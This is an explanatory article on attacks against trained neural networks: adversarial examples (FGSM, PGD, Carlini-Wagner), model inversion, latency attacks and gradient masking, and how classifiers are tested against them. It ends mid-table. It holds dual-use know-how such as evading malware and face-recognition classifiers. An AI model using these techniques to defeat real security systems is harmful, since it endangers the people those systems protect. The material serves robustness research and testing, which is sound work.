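# Adversarial, model inversion and availability attacks on deep neural networks, and how networks are tested against them

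## What can be attacked in a trained neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, often millions of them, rather than from rules written by a programmer. These networks recognise faces, read road signs and transcribe speech. They work well on inputs that resemble the examples, but the fitting does not guarantee how they will behave on inputs designed to cause trouble. The fitted numbers can also carry traces of the data used to produce them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on these weaknesses.

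Attacks on a trained network fall into three main types. An adversarial attack alters an input so that the network gives a wrong answer. Model inversion uses access to the network to reconstruct features of its training data. An availability attack prevents timely and reliable use of the network, either by ruining its overall accuracy or by increasing the computing resources it needs to run.

### The network as a function

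A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a score for each possible class. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard construction, in which nodes are arranged in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A popular activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network labels the input with the class that has the highest score.

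Huang and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs that is small enough to work through by hand. On the input (0, 1), its first hidden layer computes 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The next layer's weights turn those into 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8. Suppose the output layer copies the 3 and the 8 as the scores for class one and class two. The network then predicts class two, which has the higher score.

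Raising the first input from 0 to 0.3 while keeping the second fixed changes the scores to 5.1 and 4.1, so class one wins even though the weights haven't changed. Anyone who knows the weights can work out in advance which way to change the input. Each unit added to the first input raises the score for class one by 7 and lowers the score for class two by 13, and rates of change like these make up a gradient.

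Training uses gradients too. A loss function L(x, y; θ) measures how badly the scores for x fit the correct label y, where θ stands for all the weights and biases together. The gradient of the loss, as Pardo (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, explains to students, gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Training therefore holds the data fixed and repeatedly moves the weights a small step the other way:

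new θ = θ − η · (gradient of L with respect to θ)

Here η is the step size. Most attacks on a trained network instead hold the weights fixed, take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and change the input to increase the loss. The same procedure can maximize other quantities. An attacker can adjust an image to maximize the score for one person's class, which is the core of many inversion attacks, or to maximize the amount of computation the network performs.

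### Integrity, privacy and availability

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the system property they break. An attack breaks integrity if it forces the system to produce predictions that suit the attacker, privacy if it reveals restricted information about the training data or the model, and availability if it stops other users from getting timely and reliable access to the service.

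An office door might have a face-recognition system trained on photographs of the staff. According to *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016), such systems typically work in two stages. A detector finds the faces in the camera image, and a recogniser then runs on each face.

An intruder might attack the integrity of a face recognition network by wearing spectacle frames with a printed pattern that makes the network identify the wearer as an employee. Vassilev and colleagues list this among the first attacks on a recognition system that worked in the physical world; the frames let the wearer escape recognition or impersonate someone else.

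Through model inversion, someone with access to the recogniser can reconstruct a likeness of a named employee without going to the door or ever seeing the staff photographs. The attack produces a representative image of a class, similar in content to the training images, but does not directly return a training photograph. This distinction offers limited privacy protection when each class is one person, because the representative image is a likeness of that person.

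To attack availability, the attacker shows the camera an image that makes the detector report a crowd of faces that are not there. The later stages have to process every one of them, so the people at the door wait. The nearest measurement comes from general object detectors. In *Overload* (2023), a single crafted image took about ten times as long to process as a normal one on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for use inside devices. The final answer may still be right, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy can miss such an attack, as Gu, Gao and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). They also distinguish it from ordinary denial of service, which usually floods a server with traffic, whereas this attack needs only one well-formed input of ordinary size.

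Attacks on integrity and availability are harder to separate than the example suggests. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) describes tests on three face detectors that found every face under normal light. Under rapidly pulsed LED light, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time. The paper classes this as denial of service, which is reasonable because nobody gets recognised. But each missed face is also a wrong answer, which would make it an attack on integrity. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) had already argued that attacks on integrity and availability are closely related in goal and method. The word "availability" can also cover different problems. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) puts both a flood of wrong predictions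 and predictions that take too long under one goal. To choose a test, a tester therefore needs to know what the attacker can do as well as which property is under attack.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and of the stage at which the attack takes place. Without one, the claim that a network is secure has no definite meaning.

Attacks on integrity can be targeted or untargeted, depending on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, for example, an intruder must pass as one particular director. This is harder than an untargeted attack, in which the intruder only needs the system to give any wrong name.

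Attackers differ in how much they know about the network. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's weights and structure and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the structure but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. They also class adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence, as white-box. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do tests the system against the worst case.

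Black-box access also varies in how much of the model's output the attacker sees. If the door system displays a confidence score, the attacker can change an image slightly, see how the score changes, and so estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. If it displays only a name, the attacker learns much less from each query. The level of access can also change, because an attacker can use queries to build a working copy of the model (model extraction) and then study the copy.

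Capabilities are a separate matter from knowledge. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) draws the line at what the attacker can alter: a person may have read the whole training set and still be unable to change a record in it. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- control of training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs at the time of use
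- control of the source code
- query access
- "label limit", which is really a restriction, since it describes an attacker who can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels

A threat model for altered inputs usually also includes a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed, measured by a stated norm (a measure of size). In the toy network, the label flips once the change to the first input exceeds 0.25. If the attacker can change only that input, the network withstands a budget of 0.2 but fails at 0.3. Whether the network can be said to resist attack therefore depends on the budget the tester chose.

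Attacks also differ in when they happen. Adversarial inputs, model inversion and inputs that slow the network down all target a network that has finished training. Poisoning attacks happen earlier and corrupt the training data or the model. They include backdoors, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and activates it later.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cautions that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may have nothing to do with real ones. A white-box test of the door system probably overstates the risk from an intruder who will never see the weights. It also understates the risk from one who wears a rubber mask, because a mask changes the image more than any small perturbation budget allows.

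### Where NIST's taxonomy puts each attack

The 2025 NIST taxonomy gives each class of attack an identifier. For predictive systems such as classifiers, the entries that matter most here are these:

| Attack | Property broken | Identifier | What the attacker needs | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | Integrity | NISTAML.022 | Control of inputs | Use |
| Black-box evasion | Integrity | NISTAML.025 | Query access | Use |
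| Reconstruction, including model inversion | Privacy | NISTAML.032 | Query access | Use |
| Energy-latency | Availability | NISTAML.014 | Query access | Use |
| Data poisoning | Availability | NISTAML.013 | Control of training data | Training |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | NISTAML.024 | Control of training data | Training |

Poisoning the training data can be an attack on availability or integrity, depending on its effect. It counts against availability if it degrades the model on all inputs, and against integrity if it changes the answers for a few chosen inputs. In the report by Vassilev and colleagues, the index for predictive systems uses the unqualified name "data poisoning" only for the availability entry, while the index for generative systems lists it under both headings. The index may be unreliable, since the report's publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 of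 an error on the page where the index begins, but the main text states plainly that poisoning can violate either property.

The energy-latency row is a recent addition. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reproduces an older classification, adapted from the security researchers Biggio and Roli, in which the cell for availability attacks through test inputs is empty. The omission matters in practice because people build checklists from such tables. For example, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) maps the 2025 taxonomy to the agency's general catalogue of security controls.

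### Testing, verification and auditing

Engineers have three ways to check a network against a threat model, and a clean result means something different in each.

To test a network, the tester runs it on chosen inputs and looks for failures, such as a wrong label, or a missed deadline if running time is the concern. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, point out that a test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, whereas security requires an assurance that at most n exist. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A test that finds no failures shows only that the attacks the tester tried did not work. The network may be robust, or the attacks may have been weak or badly programmed. A network that withstands a quick attack can still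 fail against a slower one.

Verification aims to prove that no failure exists within a stated set of inputs, and such a proof is called a certificate. In the toy network, if d is the change to the first input, the score for class two exceeds the score for class one by 5 − 20d. This margin is at least 1 for every d from 0 to 0.2, so the label cannot change anywhere in that range, including at values that nobody tested.

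Real networks are much harder to verify, because different inputs switch different ReLUs on and off, which changes the simple formula each time. Huang and colleagues note that verification can be NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, so in practice an exact answer can require too much computation as networks get larger. Many verifiers therefore use approximate bounds. If such a verifier fails to produce a proof, the network may have a real weakness, or the bounds may have been too loose. Only a concrete counterexample shows that the weakness is real. A successful proof covers only a specified set of inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that nobody can list every input around which the answer should stay constant, and that the small neighbourhoods in common use are somewhat arbitrary.

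Auditing estimates how much a model leaks about its training data. It needs statistics because a single correct guess about one person could be luck. The usual instrument, according to *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), is a membership inference attack, in which the auditor tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. Often the auditor has a definite claim to check, namely that the training procedure satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the distribution of trained models. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the consequence for any membership attack:

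true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. The privacy parameter is also written ε but is unrelated to the perturbation budget; δ is a small allowance. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with δ close to zero. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can then identify at most about 2.7% of members. If an auditor's attack identifies 30% at the same false-positive rate, the claim is false and the true ε is at least about 3.4, before any correction for sampling error.

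An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot prove one. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the aim as refutation, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) expresses the outcome as the largest privacy level that the audit can confidently rule out. An audit that detects almost nothing gives a low lower bound on leakage, which a better attack might raise. An upper bound requires a proof, which holds for the software only if the programmers implemented the algorithm correctly. Cebere and colleagues checked 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy with a tool that inspects the algorithms' internal steps, and found 13 violations that undermined the stated guarantees.

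## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input altered within set limits so that the network's answer changes although the right answer does not. Take an input x with correct label y, and write δ for the change the attacker adds to it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state two conditions:

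the network's label for x + δ is not y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The formula does not include the remaining requirement, that y is still the right label for x + δ. Testers instead limit the size of δ to the budget ε and assume that a change this small cannot turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Brightening all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), gives an L∞ change of 0.1, an L2 change of 2.8 and an L0 change of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a change of 1 under all three. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for each norm and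 warned that none of the norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

### Hard cases for the definition

For an input to count as an adversarial example, the network must classify the original correctly and the perturbed version incorrectly. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who will accept any wrong class doesn't need to perturb the 20% of inputs it already gets wrong. Robust accuracy also counts those inputs as failures, so a low figure can reflect ordinary errors as well as vulnerability to attack.

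*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle. A driver would still read "stop", so the correct label had not changed. The sign is an adversarial example if the threat model limits the area an attacker may cover, but it falls outside the budget if the threat model limits the change to each pixel, because a white sticker on red paint changes some pixels a great deal.

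The result also depended on the system under attack. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole scene, and the detectors still found the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes the practical problems that people can see such stickers and that the attacker has to tamper with every sign. Its attack instead puts a sticker with faint dots on the camera.

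A small change to a text can change its correct label. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words a spammer may change, so that the message keeps its meaning. But this limit doesn't reliably preserve meaning. Adding "not" to "the payment is due" reverses the meaning, while replacing "due" with "owed" keeps it, though each edit changes only one word. A tester who attacks a text classifier therefore has to check the meaning separately.

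An image within the budget is an adversarial example only if a person would still read it correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of ε = 0.7. When pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each one by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. The 70% accuracy therefore showed that the attack used in the earlier paper was weak.

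Some related failures fall outside the definition. Carlini and Wagner exclude hidden voice commands, which a speech recogniser transcribes as words but people do not hear as speech, because these sounds do not resemble any original input. The reverse failure, in which the correct answer changes but the network's does not, is called a Type I adversarial example.

### The first attacks

Two groups published the founding results in 2013. Biggio and colleagues attacked security classifiers that score how malicious a file looks. They used the gradient to change a file step by step until its score stopped falling, bringing it back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original. They continued past the detection threshold because a defender could catch a file that had only just crossed it by adjusting the threshold slightly. Their main test used malicious PDF files, which the classifiers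 judged by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords is easy, but removing them may corrupt the file, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files.

The neural networks in that study seemed much harder to fool because their scores were almost flat far from the threshold, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

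Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked with images and gave adversarial examples their name. For a chosen wrong label t they minimised

c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t; θ)

with a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS, trying different values of c to find a small change that worked. They found one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel cut accuracy to zero. Random noise averaging 1 per pixel made the digits barely readable, yet the network still got 51% of them right. The size of a change therefore matters much less than its direction.

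The researchers also trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection. Examples made for one network raised the other's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. When the same changes were enlarged to an average size of 0.1, the error rate reached 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Because the halves shared no images, quirks of one training set could not explain why the examples fooled both networks.

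### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation, which they derived from a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Adding δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most an attacker can take off the score through pixel i is ε|wᵢ|, by lowering the pixel where its weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Over the whole image,

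largest drop = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the mean absolute weight. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 the drop is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, so a score of 2 becomes −1.92 and the answer flips. Any ε above about 0.051 would have been enough.

Random changes of the same size shift the score far less than adversarial ones, because they mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller than the adversarial shift. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

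A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is roughly so, and the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ))

where ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the input. The attack needs one gradient calculation per image. To aim for a particular wrong label t, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(x, t; θ) instead.

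Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method with ε = 0.25 on two classifiers. It raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separates threes and sevens, for which the method is exact, from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that classifies all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can overshoot or head in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

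1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

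As a formula, with Π for the correction in step 4,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y; θ)) )

Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.50, ε is 0.10 and α is 0.04. If the pixel starts at 0.53 and the gradient is positive for two steps, it moves to 0.57 and then to 0.61, and the correction brings it back to 0.60. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel moves down to 0.56. FGSM would have moved it directly to 0.60 and stopped.

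The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that there might be rare points with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks don't find. Testers now usually combine several attacks, as in the AutoAttack suite.

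### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( (highest score among the other classes) − (score of t), −κ )

The function f is positive while another class scores higher than the target class t, and reaches zero when t ties with the highest-scoring other class. The parameter κ sets the margin by which t should lead. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the decision boundary, while a larger κ produces a more confident wrong answer.

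The toy network from the previous section shows the balance. When the first input rises by d, the score for class two exceeds the score for class one by 5 − 20d, so an attacker who wants class one and can change only that input minimises d² + c · max(5 − 20d, 0). If c is below 0.025, the distance term outweighs the score term and the attack stops short of the boundary. At 0.025 or above, the minimum is at d = 0.25, where the two scores are equal. Setting κ = 1 moves the minimum to d = 0.3 once c reaches 0.03. In a real network the right c isn't known in advance, so the attack finds it by binary search.

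Two details made the attack much stronger than earlier ones. It replaces each pixel with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w, so it never has to clip the image. It also uses the network's raw scores instead of the probabilities computed from them. When the network classifies an image confidently, small changes to the image barely affect those probabilities, so a search that relies on them can stall. Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f, and the best needed about a third of the distortion of the worst.

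Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks targeted this defence and succeeded on every image, which showed that it had stopped the older attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change v that works on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If v does not change the label of an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the budget. It repeats the pass through the set until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

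On six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one perturbation changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of images that the algorithm had not used. No pixel changed by more than 10, on images whose brightest value averaged about 250. These figures count any change of label, even if the original label was wrong, which is a looser criterion than the definition of an adversarial example.

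In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) calculated a perturbation for each class directly from the network's weights, without a search or images. The perturbations fooled ImageNet networks 34% to 51% of the time.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker with only black-box access can build adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer to the target. Universal perturbations transfer fairly well. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the VGG-19 network changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the other five networks they tested.

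The attacker can make success more likely by training a substitute, a model fitted to the target model's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes this attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google. Examples built on substitutes trained with 800 queries fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. The substitute can be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that both neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, could stand in for every type of model in its tests except decision trees.

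A query attack works on the target model itself, without a substitute. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate one entry of the gradient by raising one pixel slightly, then lowering it, and dividing the difference in the loss by the distance between the two pixel values. A full estimate takes two queries per pixel in each colour channel, which is 1,568 for a greyscale MNIST digit and about 300,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Practical attacks save queries by measuring the slope of the loss along random directions that change many pixels at once.

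If the model returns only a label, the attacker has no slope to measure. They can instead start from an image that the model already labels wrongly and move it step by step towards the original, keeping only the moves that leave the label wrong. The final image is close to the original but just across the model's decision boundary.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of input space, too improbable to turn up in a test set but close to almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this. If networks' near-linear behaviour is the cause, as in the derivation above, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, and any step in roughly the right direction should reach one. They moved images along the FGSM direction and found this pattern. Carlini and Wagner later found that the score of the target class rises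 almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version.

Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A third model, whose units respond only near stored points, gave the same answer as the deep network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

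This account has gaps. Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that linearity cannot be sufficient, because some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Their rival theory, which Salvatore and colleagues include among the main explanations, is that adversarial examples arise when decision boundaries are tilted and lie close to the data. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, which a linear model would not allow. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained to resist FGSM had no resistance to PGD. Linearity explains how many small changes add up, but not why the weights give such faint patterns so much influence.

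Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of −1 or +1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robust helps on ordinary images but fails under attack. Training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, so a network will rely on non-robust features even if people do not notice them.

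To test this, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, a dog relabelled "cat" would look mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, its accuracy should have been no better than the 10% expected from guessing. It was 63.3% when the new labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

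In a second version, each class was relabelled as one fixed other class, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible features from these images would get ordinary images wrong, but the network trained on them still scored 43.7%. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from robust features that leaked through. The fixed version answers this objection because such leakage would lower the score.

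Another objection is that the explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. It is also unclear how well people can perceive the features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that in one set of experiments, people who had to pick the label a computer would give chose correctly more often than chance for most of the adversarial images. However, picking from a list of options is easier than noticing the feature unprompted.

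Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In small models, reducing superposition made the network more robust, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training, so the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability comes from the small models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

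The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

Other work links vulnerability to the number of dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments in which vulnerability to both targeted and untargeted attacks depended on the dimension of the input. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. A set that varies in so many directions comes close to almost any image.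 Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust.

Their samples began as random noise, and the search stopped as soon as the network was confident, so some of the measured spread may be left over from the noise. This is less of a problem for the comparison between networks, because all of them were tested with the same procedure, but that comparison shows only a correlation.

The strongest evidence that learned features do not fully explain adversarial examples is that untrained networks have them too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that small changes to the input can flip the answers of image networks with random weights. But geometry alone does not explain why a network trained on images of dogs altered to pass as cats can recognise real cats.

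## Testing a classifier by attacking it

Testers usually measure how well a network resists adversarial examples by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the perturbation budget. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and the attack finds adversarial versions of 35 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 55%.

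Those 55 images survived one attack, but a better attack might break ten of them, which would lower the figure to 45%. Further attacks can lower this figure but never raise it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. How close the bound is to the true value depends on the attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a weak network look strong.

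A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, one small network has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. Such close agreement is unusual because proofs often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks that were not trained with verification in mind. For most networks, the tester has only the attack's figure.

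### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks use the gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can make these attacks fail by hiding or distorting the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

A defence can make PGD fail without making the network more robust, as the toy network from the earlier sections shows. Its label flips once the first input has risen by more than 0.25. If a defender rounds that input to the nearest 0.1 before it reaches the network, the scores are constant between rounding points, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never leaves its starting point. With a budget of 0.3, it succeeds only if its random start already lies beyond 0.25. But anyone who sets the input to 0.3 still gets the wrong label, because the rounding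 has not moved the flip point.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when computing the scores and ignore it when computing the gradient. The computed slope of the gap between the two scores is then −20 again, and PGD reaches the boundary in a few steps. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

If a network adds fresh noise to its input on every run, the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation.

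Both techniques became standard after 2018, when Athalye and colleagues showed that obfuscated gradients often made new defences look strong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) puts the number of defences they broke at seven, all from one conference, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts it at eight. In response, many researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, and several of the papers proposing them had already reported adaptive tests. A defence's designers may not look hard enough for its weak point, or may not find it. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

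The problem persists in newer defences. Diffusion purification uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. According to Talluri's review, its apparent robustness collapsed in 2025 when researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. The same review cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used training method, masks gradients under some settings. A tester therefore cannot rule out masking just because a defence uses no rounding or noise.

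Some checks can expose gradient masking. An attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does, since it has less information. More steps should not make an attack weaker. At a perturbation budget large enough to turn every image grey, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. One defence on the leaderboard, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which disrupts gradients. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under the standard test, but fell to 7.40% when an evaluation repeated a gradient-free attack 30 times. An adaptive attack on a different network with the same defence left 0.16%.

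### AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill, and two testers may do it differently. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, offers a fixed alternative that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself during the attack, so the tester cannot spoil the result by choosing a bad one.
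- **Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss** runs the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores.
- **FAB**, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class.
- **Square Attack** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores, so a zero gradient cannot stop it.

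The ratio loss deals with a simple kind of masking. Suppose the correct class scores 8 and the others score 3 and 1. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no label, but it makes the network so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The ratio loss is

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

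which is −5/7 here, both before and after the multiplication. Its gradient survives too.

Croce and colleagues give a small example in the instructions for their software. A network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy made it misclassify 19 of those 46, and Auto-PGD with the ratio loss made it misclassify one more. That left 26 of the 50 classified correctly, a robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 images had left 58%.

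A difference of a few points matters, because new defences often claim improvements of that size. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested add-on modules for an adversarially trained network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. CAS and CIFS are earlier modules that suppress parts of the network carrying non-robust features, and A3 is their own:

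| Network | Ordinary accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No add-on | 85.04% | 56.96% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 56.81% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
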